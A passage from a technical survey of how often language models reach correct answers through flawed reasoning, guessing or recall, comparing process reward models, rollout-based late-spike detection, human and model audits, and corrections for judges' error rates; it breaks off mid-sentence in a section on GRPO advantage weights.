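Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) on Alibaba's Qwen team made the most direct comparison in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained separate PRMs on labels from rollouts, from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that judged each step, and from people. The first two sets of labels covered the same 860,000 solutions, and the human labels came from the smaller PRM800K set.

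They tested each PRM in two ways. In the best-of-8 test, the PRM picks one of eight solutions, and only the final answer counts. On ProcessBench, the score is F1, the harmonic mean of the percentage of flawed traces in which the PRM finds the first error and the percentage of sound traces it accepts.

| Source of labels | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1, average | F1 on GSM8K | F1 on Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) |
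|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 65.9% | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 |
| Model judge | 65.3% | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 |
| People | 64.9% | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 |

The two tests rank the sources in opposite orders. The best-of-8 differences are small, and none of the three PRMs beats majority voting, which scores 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the many solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. A PRM loses no points on best-of-8 for tolerating these solutions and can lose points for correctly marking them down.

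Rollout labels did best on the easy problems in GSM8K and much worse on hard ones. On OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems, the PRM trained on rollouts accepted only 41% of the sound traces, compared with 97% for the one trained on the judge's labels. We would expect this if the completer often failed after correct steps. The comparison with human labels is less direct, because people labelled different solutions.

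One of their tests measured how well PRMs detect spurious successes, using the 521 ProcessBench traces that have a correct answer but an error in the reasoning. A PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd rollout labels identified the error in 19 of them, and the same base model trained on human labels identified it in 174. A third version, trained only on solutions where the rollouts and the judge agreed on the location of the first error, identified it in 290. In an earlier trial, this filter had removed about 60% of the data.

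A stricter hard label that required five correct continuations out of eight would reduce the false-positive rate for blind guessing on four options from 90% to 2.7%. But when Zhang and colleagues raised the threshold in steps of one eighth, the PRMs got worse on both tests, probably because a stricter threshold also rejects many correct steps on hard problems.

Researchers also disagree about soft labels. Luo and colleagues found that PRMs trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for PRMs trained on hard labels. Wang, Li and colleagues found little difference in how well the two kinds of PRM chose solutions. Zhang and colleagues also found little difference at first, but after they filtered the data, hard labels did much better than soft ones. Filtering removes many of the false positives that hurt hard labels, but a soft label still gives a correct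 step a low score if the problem is difficult.

PRMs may not even estimate prefix values well. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin and Pleiss, 2025) reports that a Qwen PRM tested on 23 maths problems approximated prefix values poorly and became less reliable deeper into the trace.

### Two out of eight is not exactly 25%

A label from eight continuations is a rough measure even of prefix value. If the true value is 0.5, two or fewer continuations will be correct 14% of the time. Ordinary training with soft labels would then use 2/8 as the exact target.

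*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats the count as binomial evidence instead. Its model, BetaPRM, predicts a Beta distribution for the prefix value, with a mean and a concentration that is higher when the prediction is more certain. The training loss is the negative log probability of the observed count under this distribution.

For example, suppose the predicted mean is 0.5 and there are 16 continuations. A very concentrated prediction gives eight successes a probability of 19.6% and four successes a probability of 2.8%. A flat prediction gives every count from 0 to 16 the same probability, 5.9%. The model therefore does better with concentrated predictions where counts usually land close to the predicted mean, and with flatter predictions elsewhere.

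Li and colleagues trained BetaPRM on visual maths problems with 16 continuations per prefix. Using BetaPRM to pick the best of 16 solutions gave an average accuracy 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher than using an ordinary PRM, depending on the base model. They could also stop sampling early when the leading solution was reliably ahead, which saved up to a third of the tokens.

BetaPRM was about as good as an ordinary PRM at finding wrong steps. That makes sense, because the binomial model accounts only for sampling noise. If the completer repairs a wrong step in 12 of 16 continuations, the prefix value really is about 0.75, and estimating it more precisely doesn't reveal the mistake.

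### Traces that come right at the very end

So far, each prefix value has labeled one step. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, instead plotted the value along whole traces to see when a model gets closer to the answer. They call this value the potential and estimate it from 128 continuations per prefix, which gives a standard error of at most 4.4 percentage points.

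The curve for every correct trace must end near 1, because the last prefix contains the answer. Bachmann and colleagues prove that the average curve over correct traces also can't fall at any step. Suppose half of all attempts take a step that leads to a value of 0.9, and the other half take one that leads to 0.1. The average value over all attempts is 0.5, but 90% of the correct traces took the better step, so their average is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Looking only at correct traces therefore guarantees some rise, and the useful information is when it happens.

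Individual curves are often erratic. Some rise sharply when the model completes a difficult step, and some drop when it pursues an approach that fails. Others stay near zero for almost the whole trace and then jump. In one such trace, Qwen3-0.6B worked at length without making progress, then gave the correct answer, 80, and wrote that its earlier reasoning did not support that answer.

To count such cases, the researchers divided each trace into 20 chunks and called a correct answer a guess, or late spike, if the value at the second-to-last point was below 5%. They sampled 128 attempts per question and excluded questions that the model always solved. The table gives late spikes as a share of the remaining correct answers. They tested only two of these models on GPQA Diamond, the set of graduate-level science questions.

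| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20% | 1% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | 1% | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 1.8% | 17.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5% | 1.5% | |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10% | 1.4% | |
| Qwen3-32B | 0% | 0.9% | |

The differences between models on the AIME could arise even if weaker models guess no more readily when stuck. Suppose every failed line of reasoning ends in a guess that succeeds 0.5% of the time. A weak model that reasons soundly in 20 of 1,000 attempts gets about 5 lucky answers from the other 980, so 20% of its correct answers are lucky. A strong model that reasons soundly in 800 attempts gets about one lucky answer from the other 200, which is about 0.1% of its correct answers.

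GPQA questions have four options, so the researchers raised the threshold to 25% for them. This probably makes the count too low. If a model is about to guess blindly, the true value is 25%, and the estimate from 128 continuations will fall below that slightly less than half the time. A model that has ruled out two options and guesses between the others has a value of 50% and will almost never be flagged.

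Looking for late spikes also misses spurious successes where the value is high from early on. If a model recalls the answer, most continuations will be correct whatever the trace contains. The same is true after a pupil's trick such as striking out the sixes. And if a model guesses in the middle of a trace, then justifies the guess for several paragraphs, the jump comes too early to count as a late spike.

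Bachmann and colleagues used late spikes to correct pass@k, the same measure as pass@N. They stopped counting answers flagged by late spikes as successes for the two Qwen2.5 models on AIME 2025, and found that the ordinary scores could be heavily inflated.

### Was it a guess or a final insight?

A late jump can also come from sound reasoning. Suppose every step of a trace is valid up to a final multiplication, which the model gets right 4% of the time. If it gets the multiplication right, the value jumps from 4% to 100% and the method counts the answer as a guess. The corrected pass@k would then exclude a correct answer reached by valid reasoning.

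The researchers' own examples show that this is a realistic concern. In one trace, Qwen2.5-7B made the last big jump on a simple arithmetic step, although it had reliably done harder arithmetic just before. In another, setting up and solving most of a system of equations hardly raised the value, but substituting one known number to find the other raised it sharply. Steps that are difficult for a model can be trivial for a human reader. Bachmann and colleagues still connect late spikes "almost uniquely" with guessing, but they support this with examples and don't count how many flagged traces were really guesses.

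Further sampling from the same model doesn't settle the matter. The forum post *Sometimes a reasoning model appears to pass through the correct answer* describes a related experiment, in which a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model was interrupted at points along its trace and made to answer immediately. On 179 of 1,198 multiple-choice questions, the model gave the right answer at some point but finished with a wrong one. The author suggests this may reflect "fragile correctness", in which the model favours the right answer but further reasoning can lead it away.

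A commenter proposed cutting the trace at the point where the answer was right and sampling continuations from there. If most continuations ended in wrong answers, giving a low prefix value, that would be evidence of a fragile state. The author replied that the prefix value would also be low if the question was hard and the model had briefly guessed right.

When the author reran the questions, the model again lost a correct answer in 47% of cases. In about a quarter, it had given that answer a probability above 0.9. Such confident answers are harder to explain as random guesses, but high confidence doesn't rule out recall or a bad method.

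A stronger completer might help separate guesses from insights. Bachmann and colleagues found that Qwen3-0.6B solved more problems when it could start from as little as 20% of a larger model's trace, so useful partial work can transfer between models. Conversely, a larger model could continue the small model's trace from just before a late spike. If the larger model solves the question 30% of the time alone and 90% of the time from that prefix, the small model probably made useful progress before its final step. If both rates are 30%, a guess is more likely.

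### Paying for the continuations

All these estimates require a lot of generated text. Sampling N continuations at each of C points produces about NC/2 times as much text as the original trace, because the average continuation is half as long as the trace. Drawing a single curve with 128 continuations at each of 20 points therefore takes about 1,280 traces' worth of text. Labelling ten steps with eight continuations each takes about 40 traces' worth.

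Sun and colleagues start the halving search earlier in the trace on hard questions and later on easy ones, and also vary the number of continuations. Together these changes reduce the labelling work by 64% compared with checking the steps in order.

Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, mostly avoid generating continuations. They measure how much a step raises the model's log-probability of the reference answer, then subtract the average change for several wrong answers. If a step raises the probability of the reference answer from 10% to 40% and halves that of each wrong answer, it scores ln 4 + ln 2, or about 2.1. Labelling steps this way took 84% less time and generated 98% fewer tokens than labelling them from rollouts, and the resulting PRM did better on a benchmark of step-level judgements. But the score still measures movement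 towards the right answer, so an invalid step that reaches it, such as striking out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, would probably score highly.

Some methods also save compute by not checking the reasoning behind correct answers. OmegaPRM searches for errors only in traces that end in a wrong answer. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that traces with right answers may contain flawed steps, but they consider 80 continuations per trace too much compute to spend on finding them. They therefore accept these traces as sound when the model usually solves the question, so any that reached the right answer through flawed steps enter the training data as examples of good reasoning.

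## What audits of reasoning traces find

In an audit, a person or a model judges whether a trace is sound. This measures the spurious share far more directly than a guessing model or a set of continuations, so audits are the natural check on indirect estimates. But published audits put the spurious share anywhere from about 1% to 100%. Auditors' mistakes explain some of this spread, but differences in the models audited, the problems and the definition of a flaw probably explain more.

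### Sixteen per cent or one per cent

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues audited GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. They kept only questions with an exact answer, so the models couldn't pick from a list of options. Each model wrote one solution per question in numbered steps, and 154 of the 237 solutions had the right answer.

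Physicists annotated 174 of the solutions, and two language models debated all of them. The lead author then settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. The auditors looked for the first false step in each solution and found one in 24 of the 154 solutions with correct answers (16%).

The researchers also sorted these 24 errors by their role in the solution. Eight were in explorations that the model abandoned or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were numerical or algebraic errors too small to change the answer. Only two solutions, 1.3% of the correct ones, had no valid argument for their answer. One of the two questions asked how a mute on a violin's bridge changes a parameter, which was a resonance frequency. The model answered "down" because the amplitude decreases. That answer was correct only because the mute's extra mass also lowers the resonance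 frequency.

By the definition of a spurious success used here, the share is therefore close to 1%, or 6% if the seven harmless calculation errors also count. The estimate is rough because it rests on only two cases, and a true share of 4% would be consistent with it. The auditors also knew the right answers, which may have made them more likely to miss subtle errors.

Other audits of recent models also find many flaws that don't matter much. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which maps how the steps of a trace depend on one another, reports that most wrong steps aren't used to derive the final answer. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) used a panel of models to read the traces of Nemotron 3 Super, an open-weight Nvidia model, on the 2026 AIME. Traces with correct answers averaged 0.99 defects, of which 0.17 were fatal. At most 17% of those traces therefore had a fatal defect, and fewer did if some had several.

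### Audited rates for other models

Small models do much worse. In the hand-labelled data from Mang and colleagues, annotators judged 152 of 403 correct solutions (38%) from the outcome-trained model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen, to be unsound. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Claude judge 2,000 samples from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model, and it found flawed reasoning in 26% of those with correct answers. In one example, the model looked for a counterfeit among coins of 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams by weighing the two lightest against the two heaviest. The heavier side would sink whether or not a coin was fake, but the model still gave the right number of weighings.

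*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) gives even higher rates, 50% to 69% for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It counts a correct answer as flawed if its trace scores below 0.8 on a reasoning scale, so the rates depend on that threshold. The paper suggests that the worst model may simply have written longer traces, which leave more room for errors.

The most extreme figures come from a manual audit by Mahdavi and colleagues, which Arkoudas and Batzoglou describe. The audit used 455 problems from International Mathematical Olympiad shortlists. Among solutions with the right final answer, only 12.5% of o1's and 14.3% of o3-mini's were fully correct, and none of DeepSeek R1's were. Those percentages match one in eight and one in seven, so each may be based on only a few solutions with the right final answer.

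In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained very small models on artificial word problems for which a program can check every step, so they used no human or model judges.

| Audit | Models | Problems | Auditor | What counts as flawed | Flawed share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeadon and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79 physics questions | Physicists and models | Any false step | 24 of 154 (16%) |
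| Same audit | Same | Same | Same | No valid argument for the answer | 2 of 154 (1%) |
| Mang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, trained on outcomes | Four maths benchmarks | Four annotators | Six types of failure | 152 of 403 (38%) |
| Ye and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Maths problems | Claude | Flawed reasoning | 26% |
| *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* | Three 7–8B models | Science, maths and general knowledge | Reasoning score | Score below 0.8 | 50–69% |
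| Puduppully and colleagues | 124-million-parameter model | Artificial word problems | Program | Any failed check | 0.5–32% |
| Mahdavi and colleagues | o1, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and others | 455 olympiad problems | People | Anything short of fully correct | 86–100% |

### Harder problems have higher rates

Wang and colleagues had people check solutions from Llama and Qwen models for skipped reasoning, logical errors, calculation errors and misunderstood concepts. For the largest Qwen maths model, the spurious share, meaning the proportion of correct answers with flawed reasoning, was higher on harder benchmarks. On AIME problems, general-purpose Llama models had higher spurious shares than specialised maths models. Even a Qwen maths model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower share than a Llama model with 70 billion, mainly because the Llama model skipped steps more often. In one solution,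 the Llama model described a plan in seven steps with headings, did no calculations, and gave the correct answer, 245.

These shares describe solutions that a reward model picked from 256 attempts, so they may not hold for a typical correct solution. Annotators could also overlook minor errors, and which errors count as minor is a matter of judgement. One solution listed as a false positive gives ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as 3.318. The true value is 3.847, but the solution only needed the whole-number part, which is 3 either way.

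The accuracy formula predicts some increase with difficulty, because sound solutions are rarer on hard problems.

Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations, then tested it on 4,096 problems at each of several lengths. The share of correct answers with invalid traces rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23.

A typical invalid step uses the wrong quantity. In one example problem, the number of salivary glands per manatee and the number of manatees per salt marsh are both 21, so a trace that adds the manatees where it should add the glands would get the right total by coincidence. But 352 of the 750 invalid traces at 23 operations failed to parse, which may reflect formatting errors more than reasoning errors. Counting only traces that passed the format and arithmetic checks but didn't fit the problem lowers the invalid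 share from 31.6% to 16%.

All the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 22, so the task is also a good test of the correction for guessing. The model's accuracy at 23 operations was 58%. With a guessing rate of 1/23, the correction implies that 3% of correct answers were guesses. Always answering 0 is right about 15% of the time, because a zero stays zero through every multiplication. Using that rate raises the estimate to 13%. Both estimates are well below the 31.6% of correct answers that had invalid traces. If every valid trace reached the right answer, invalid traces were right about 30% of the time, far more often than blind guessing would be.

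### Problems chosen for their spurious answers

Mang and colleagues also tested leading models on the 32 problems where every correct answer from their small model had been spurious. Each model made one attempt per problem, and people read the solutions.

| Model | Spurious successes among correct answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 of 29 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 of 27 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 of 26 | 42% |
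| o4-mini | 12 of 25 | 48% |

The selection favours problems on which a shortcut leads to the right answer. In one geometry problem, four points lie on a line, and every model overlooked that they could come in a different order. These rates therefore don't estimate how often the models' correct answers are spurious in general, and they would probably be lower on ordinary problems.

The samples are also small, so GPT-5's result is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from 4% to 32% on such problems. o4-mini tended to write very short solutions, which the annotators found hard to assess, so some of its 12 may be sound arguments with steps left out.

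### Counting only sound successes

Wen and colleagues propose a stricter version of pass@N, called CoT-Pass@K, that requires at least one attempt with both a right answer and a sound trace (CoT stands for "chain of thought"). If D of G sampled attempts meet both conditions, the estimate for K attempts is

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (G − D choose K) / (G choose K)

The fraction is the probability that K attempts drawn from the G attempts include none of the D sound successes. If 8 of 32 attempts have the right answer but only 2 of those 8 have sound reasoning, ordinary pass@8 is 93% and CoT-Pass@8 is 44%.

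Wen and colleagues also report the fraction of correct answers that are sound, which is 1 minus the spurious share. They calculate it for each question and then average over questions, which can give a very different result from pooling all correct answers. In the earlier example with one easy and one hard question, the pooled share was 20%, but the average of the two questions' shares is 36%.

A language model with 8 billion parameters judged each trace several times. Wen and colleagues then applied a lenient rule that accepts a trace if any reading accepts it, a majority rule that accepts it if most do, and a strict rule that accepts it only if all do. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts an unsound trace 20% of the time and reads it three times, with independent mistakes. The lenient rule accepts 49% of unsound traces, the majority rule 10% and the strict rule 1%. But if the judge also wrongly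 rejects 20% of sound traces, the strict rule rejects 49% of those. In practice the same model will tend to repeat its mistakes, so extra readings help less than these figures suggest.

Mang and colleagues' Verified Pass@N works the same way, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. Their outcome-trained model found the right answer to 58% of AIME 2024 problems within 1,024 attempts, but Gemini accepted a solution for only 27%.

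Even the verified figure can be too high when N is large. If the judge misses 3% of unsound solutions, and a problem has 50 spurious successes and no sound ones, the judge has a 78% chance of accepting at least one, again assuming its mistakes are independent.

### Right answers without any working

Models can often find the answer without a derivation. Mang and colleagues made a small model answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers with beam search, which keeps the most probable partial answers at each step. These candidates included the right answer for at least about a third of problems on every benchmark. They included it for 83% of problems where the model's trace had jumped to the answer without explanation, compared with 63% where the trace had another kind of flaw. If the 83% comes from the 21 such jumps in the hand-labelled data, its standard error is about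 eight points, so the difference is only suggestive.

The researchers concluded that the model had probably memorised some answers during its initial training. They ruled out the possibility that the problems were easy, because the model solved fewer than 20% of the competition problems per attempt even with working. They also ruled out easily guessed answers, because the right answer turned up about as often on OlympiadBench, where answers include formulas and intervals, as on the AIME.

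But another of their examples, like the earlier one with the answer 809, looks at least partly like estimation. For a problem whose answer is 540, they print 13 of the candidates, and 11 of these are, like 540, multiples of 12. Among 13 random whole numbers, only about one would be. The model seems to have worked out something about the answer without writing it down. Similarly, when Puduppully and colleagues trained a model to write only answers, it got 88% of new problems right within the range of lengths it had trained on. It could hardly have memorised those answers, because the program that generates the problems can produce a practically unlimited supply.

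Either way, the success rate of unsound traces no longer depends on the number of possible answers. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at an AIME problem, reasons soundly to the right answer in 300 and gets stuck in the other 700. If it guesses blindly when stuck, it will get fewer than one of the 700 right on average. If it instead writes down a recalled answer that is right 20% of the time, it will get 140 right. Then 140 of the 440 correct answers, or 32%, are spurious, but a correction for guessing that assumes a 1/1,000 chance of success would put the share at about 0.1%.

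Making a question harder to guess doesn't prevent a model from getting it right by recalling the answer. The recall rate also varies with the model and the question, so no single guessing rate will fit a whole benchmark.

### How good are the auditors?

Mang and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgments with those of human annotators on 859 solutions with correct final answers. The solutions came from the outcome-trained model and one trained with rewards for reasoning. The annotators judged 304 solutions unsound, and Gemini flagged 295 of them, a sensitivity of 97%. Gemini accepted 462 of the 555 solutions that the annotators judged sound, a specificity of 83%.

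Of the 388 solutions Gemini flagged as unsound, people had accepted 93, nearly a quarter. As a result, Gemini put the spurious share at 45%, while people put it at 35%. The paper describes Gemini as making very few false accusations, but its headline precision of 98% is for recognising sound solutions, not unsound ones.

Older judges were much worse. GPT-4o and two large open models did poorly on 453 solutions that Wang and colleagues had labelled by hand. In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to classify errors in solutions to grade-school problems, and it matched the human labels 57.8% of the time. Half of the 200 test solutions had no errors, so a judge that always answered "no errors" would have scored 50%.

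Expert review can also show that a model auditor's estimates are too low. For *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), people with PhDs checked 300 maths, physics and chemistry solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for shortcuts. The model auditor's shortcut rates all rose when adjusted to match the experts' judgements. The experts and the auditor both flagged 67 of the solutions, but agreed on the kind of shortcut in only 48% of those. Automatic counts of each type of failure therefore deserve less trust than automatic counts of all failures.

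Human judgments of reasoning traces are also imperfect. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a trace contained an error and 43% of the time on which step it was in. In the main study, the physicists and the debating models agreed for 79% of traces on whether there was an error. The lead author assigned the final label for 16 of the 24 flawed solutions with correct answers.

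### Showing the judge the right answer

Many audits give the judge the reference answer. Yeadon and colleagues tested the effect of this by having eight language models look for errors in the 237 physics solutions, with and without the answer. When they supplied the answer, they told the models it was known to be correct and warned them that a right answer doesn't imply sound reasoning.

When judges saw the correct answer, the average of their sensitivity and specificity rose from 64% to 80%. The gain in error detection came from solutions with wrong answers, where the judge only has to compare two answers and detection rose by 30 points. On the 24 flawed solutions with correct answers, detection went from 52% to 44%. The 95% interval for this change runs from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 3, so the study doesn't establish that seeing the answer makes judges miss more of these flaws, but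 it gives no sign that the answer helps. A program that only compared final answers would have averaged 89% without finding any of the 24.

A further experiment gives firmer evidence that judges rely on the reference answer. The researchers left the solutions unchanged and gave seven of the models a false reference answer. When the false answer matched a solution's wrong conclusion, the models flagged the solution 66 percentage points less often than with the true answer, and 39 points less often than with no answer. In 177 cases, a model identified the exact location of the first error when it had no reference answer. When given the matching false answer, the model accepted the solution in 98 of those cases.

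The opposite swap made the models report errors that weren't there. When the false answer contradicted a sound solution, the flag rate rose by 58 points, and 83% of the new flags were for a step in the middle of the reasoning. This matters for real benchmarks because the researchers found faulty reference answers for 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely.

In the audit by Mang and colleagues, Gemini had a sensitivity of 97%, which shows that a judge can find most flaws even when it sees the answer. They gave Gemini a list of six kinds of failure and asked it why the flawed method had still produced the right answer. The solutions also came from small models, whose mistakes may have been easier to spot.

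### Correcting the flagged rate

If the judge's error rates are known, simple algebra can correct its count. A judge flags some spurious successes and, by mistake, some sound ones:

flagged rate = share × sensitivity + (1 − share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the share gives

spurious share = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the formula used earlier to estimate the number of aberrant respondents from a person-fit index, with 1 − specificity as the false-alarm rate. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9 flags 20% of correct answers. The estimated share of spurious answers is 0.1/0.6, or 16.7%. Out of 1,000 correct answers, 167 would be spurious, and the judge would flag 117 of those along with 83 sound ones. The total of 200 flags is fairly close to the number of spurious answers, although about four in ten flags are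 wrong.

This correction can be tested on the data from Mang and colleagues. The table shows Gemini's flagged rate on each of their four benchmarks, corrected using Gemini's sensitivity and specificity on the other three.

| Benchmark | Correct solutions | Flagged by Gemini | Corrected | Judged unsound by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 316 | 30% | 18% | 14% |
| AIME 2024 | 71 | 51% | 42% | 41% |
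| AMC 2023 | 236 | 52% | 43% | 45% |
| OlympiadBench | 236 | 58% | 50% | 53% |

The corrected figure is closer to the human figure in every case. The correction matters most on MATH, where spurious successes are rare and more than half of Gemini's flags were false alarms.

Correcting for the judge's error rates works here because the judge, the small models and the annotators stay the same. Using error rates from another study is riskier. Ye and colleagues report that Claude flagged 26% of correct answers. The true share would be about 12% if Claude's error rates matched Gemini's, but 33% if its sensitivity were 0.7 and its specificity 0.95.

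When a judge is weak, small errors in its measured error rates can change the corrected estimate a lot, even if those rates come from the right data. With the answer visible, the average monitor in the physics study had a sensitivity of 44% on flawed solutions with correct answers and a specificity of 76%. It would flag about 27% of the solutions with correct answers, when 16% contain a false step. The correction recovers the 16%, but an error of two percentage points in the specificity would move the estimate to 6% or 23%. Having experts read 100 randomly chosen solutions with correct answers would give a standard error of under four percentage points, not counting the experts' own mistakes.

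## The methods compared on the same traces

Published results for guessing models, rollouts and audits come from different AI models and problems, so they can't be compared directly. An invented data set can at least show what each method would find and miss in the same traces.

### One invented data set

All the numbers in this example are invented. A model gets 1,000 four-option questions right. A perfect reader of the traces would find 700 sound arguments, 100 blind guesses, 80 recalled answers and 120 arguments with errors that cancel or don't matter. The true spurious share is therefore 30%.

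The correction for guessing also needs the number of wrong answers. With four options, three blind guesses fail for every one that succeeds, so the correction counts one lucky guess for every three wrong answers. If the model got 300 questions wrong, all by guessing, the estimate is 100 lucky guesses, or 10% of the correct answers. This estimate is correct for blind guesses but leaves out the other 200 spurious successes.

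If the model got 900 questions wrong, 600 of them through miscalculation, the correction would count 300 lucky guesses. The estimate would then be 30%, but only by coincidence, because it would include 200 lucky guesses that never happened and leave out the recalled answers and faulty arguments.

Person-fit indices describe a whole row of answers, so the closest comparison for single answers is the squared residual of each right answer. Suppose 45 right answers exceed the usual cut-off of 3.84 under a response model without a guessing parameter, and 30 of them are lucky guesses, 10 are recalled and 5 are sound. The other 70 lucky guesses stay below the cut-off because they fell on easier questions, where the model assigns a right answer a higher probability. Faulty arguments that usually work make right answers more common on the questions where they are used, which also raises the probability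 the model assigns to those answers.

To look for late jumps, a researcher samples 128 continuations from just before each final answer and flags the trace if fewer than 40% are correct. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so this test flags nearly all 100 guesses. We assume it also flags 14 sound traces whose last step was hard for the model. It misses recalled answers if most continuations also produce them by recall, as well as faulty arguments that reliably lead to the right answer. An answer recalled less reliably, for example in only 20% of continuations, would look like a guess.

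Finally, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9 reads every trace. It flags 210 of the 300 spurious successes and 70 of the 700 sound answers, for a total of 280, or 28% of the 1,000 answers. Correcting for the judge's error rates gives 30%.

| Method | Sound answers flagged (of 700) | Blind guesses found (of 100) | Recalled answers found (of 80) | Faulty arguments found (of 120) | Estimated spurious share |
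|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction for guessing | Can't flag single answers | | | | 10% |
| Squared residuals | 5 | 30 | 10 | 0 | None |
| Late jumps | 14 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 11% |
| Audit | 70 | 90 | 60 | 60 | 28%, corrected to 30% |

The audit performs best partly because we gave it the right error rates. The judge in the table flags 90% of the guesses but only half of the faulty arguments, so its sensitivity for this mixture is 0.7. If another model's 300 spurious successes were all faulty arguments, the judge would flag 150 of them, along with 70 sound answers. The same correction would give a spurious share of 20% instead of the true 30%.

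The methods also need different data and describe different things:

| Method | Input | What it describes | Main assumption | Typical failure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction for guessing | Right and wrong answers, number of options | A benchmark or a question | Whoever doesn't know the answer guesses blindly | Misses recall and faulty arguments | Almost none |
| Three-parameter model | Answers from many models, including weak ones | A question, at each level of ability | All models that don't know the answer guess equally well | Counts shortcuts as knowledge | Running many models |
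| Person fit | The same response matrix | One respondent's answers | The response model suits normal respondents | Misses luck on easy questions | Almost none once the matrix exists |
| Rollouts | Partial traces and a reference answer | One trace | A model continues correctly only from sound reasoning | Misses recall, flags hard last steps | About 6 traces' worth of text per trace for 128 continuations from the 95% point |
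| Audit | The traces | One trace, or a benchmark after correction | The judge's error rates are known | Misses subtle errors | One reading per trace, plus expert readings to measure the error rates |

### Picking a sound trace

Guessing models can be useful even when they estimate the spurious share badly. Schumann and Riezler tested whether solvability, the probability that a model's success rate on a question is above chance, helps find traces with sound reasoning. For each of 200 questions, a selection method picked one of several traces that all reached the correct answer. GPT-4.1 then judged whether the chosen trace's reasoning was sound.

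Schumann and Riezler started with an outcome reward model, a small network that learns to predict from a trace whether its answer is right. The training target is normally 1 for a trace with a right answer and 0 for any other. They replaced the 1 with the question's solvability. On a five-option question, a trace with a right answer then has a target of 0.95 if 10 of 32 attempts were right, but only 0.08 if 3 were.

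The table gives the percentage of picks that were sound. The first three columns are for traces from the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and the last is for the 8-billion-parameter one.

| How the trace is picked | AQuA, 1B | MATH, 1B | GSM8K, 1B | AQuA, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest | 26.0 | 27.0 | 47.5 | 53.0 |
| At random | 47.0 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 81.5 |
| Shortest | 47.0 | 51.5 | 65.0 | 87.0 |
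| Most confident final answer | 57.5 | 48.5 | 76.5 | 84.0 |
| Outcome reward model | 67.3 | 64.5 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| The same, weighted by solvability | 70.0 | 65.7 | 88.7 | 92.0 |
| Best possible | 79.5 | 80.0 | 93.5 | 96.0 |

On AQuA, the ordinary reward model accounts for 20 of the 23 points gained over random picks from the smaller Llama model. It learned only from final answers, so the features it uses to predict a right answer must often accompany sound reasoning. Weighting by solvability adds 2.7 points, or five or six questions out of 200. The gain is small, but it appears for both models on all three data sets, and permutation tests give p-values of 0.01 and 0.001 for the two models.

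All correct traces for a question have the same solvability, so the weighting doesn't directly distinguish between them. It probably helps because the reward model is trained on low targets for traces that happened to be right on questions the answering model couldn't solve. It can then give low scores to similar-looking traces on other questions.

These results depend on GPT-4.1's judgements, which seem good enough for the comparison. On 200 GSM8K traces with human labels, it accepted 103 of the 109 sound ones and rejected all 91 flawed ones. It also rejected 41 of 200 published AQuA solutions. Schumann and Riezler read those 41 and found an error in every one.

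The longest traces were much less likely to be sound than randomly chosen ones. But Qian and colleagues found signs that short traces are less reliable. They took correct traces from two 30-billion-parameter models, cut each one after 90% of the reasoning, and sampled continuations. For short traces on hard problems, only 74% of continuations were correct, and the rate was higher for longer traces.

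The two results may well be compatible. Schumann and Riezler compared traces for the same question, and a long trace from a small model has more room for errors. Qian and colleagues compared traces across questions and measured how reliably a model reached the answer, not whether its reasoning was sound. Either way, trace length alone is a poor sign of guessing.

### Why a lone correct answer gets the largest weight

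Group-relative training expresses how a rollout compares with the rest of its group as a number, the advantage. In GRPO, the best-known version, it is

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The sign of the advantage sets whether training makes the rollout more or less likely, and the size sets how hard it pushes. If a fraction p of the group is correct, with rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). A correct rollout therefore has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), and a wrong one has −√(p/(1 − p)). For a group of 16:

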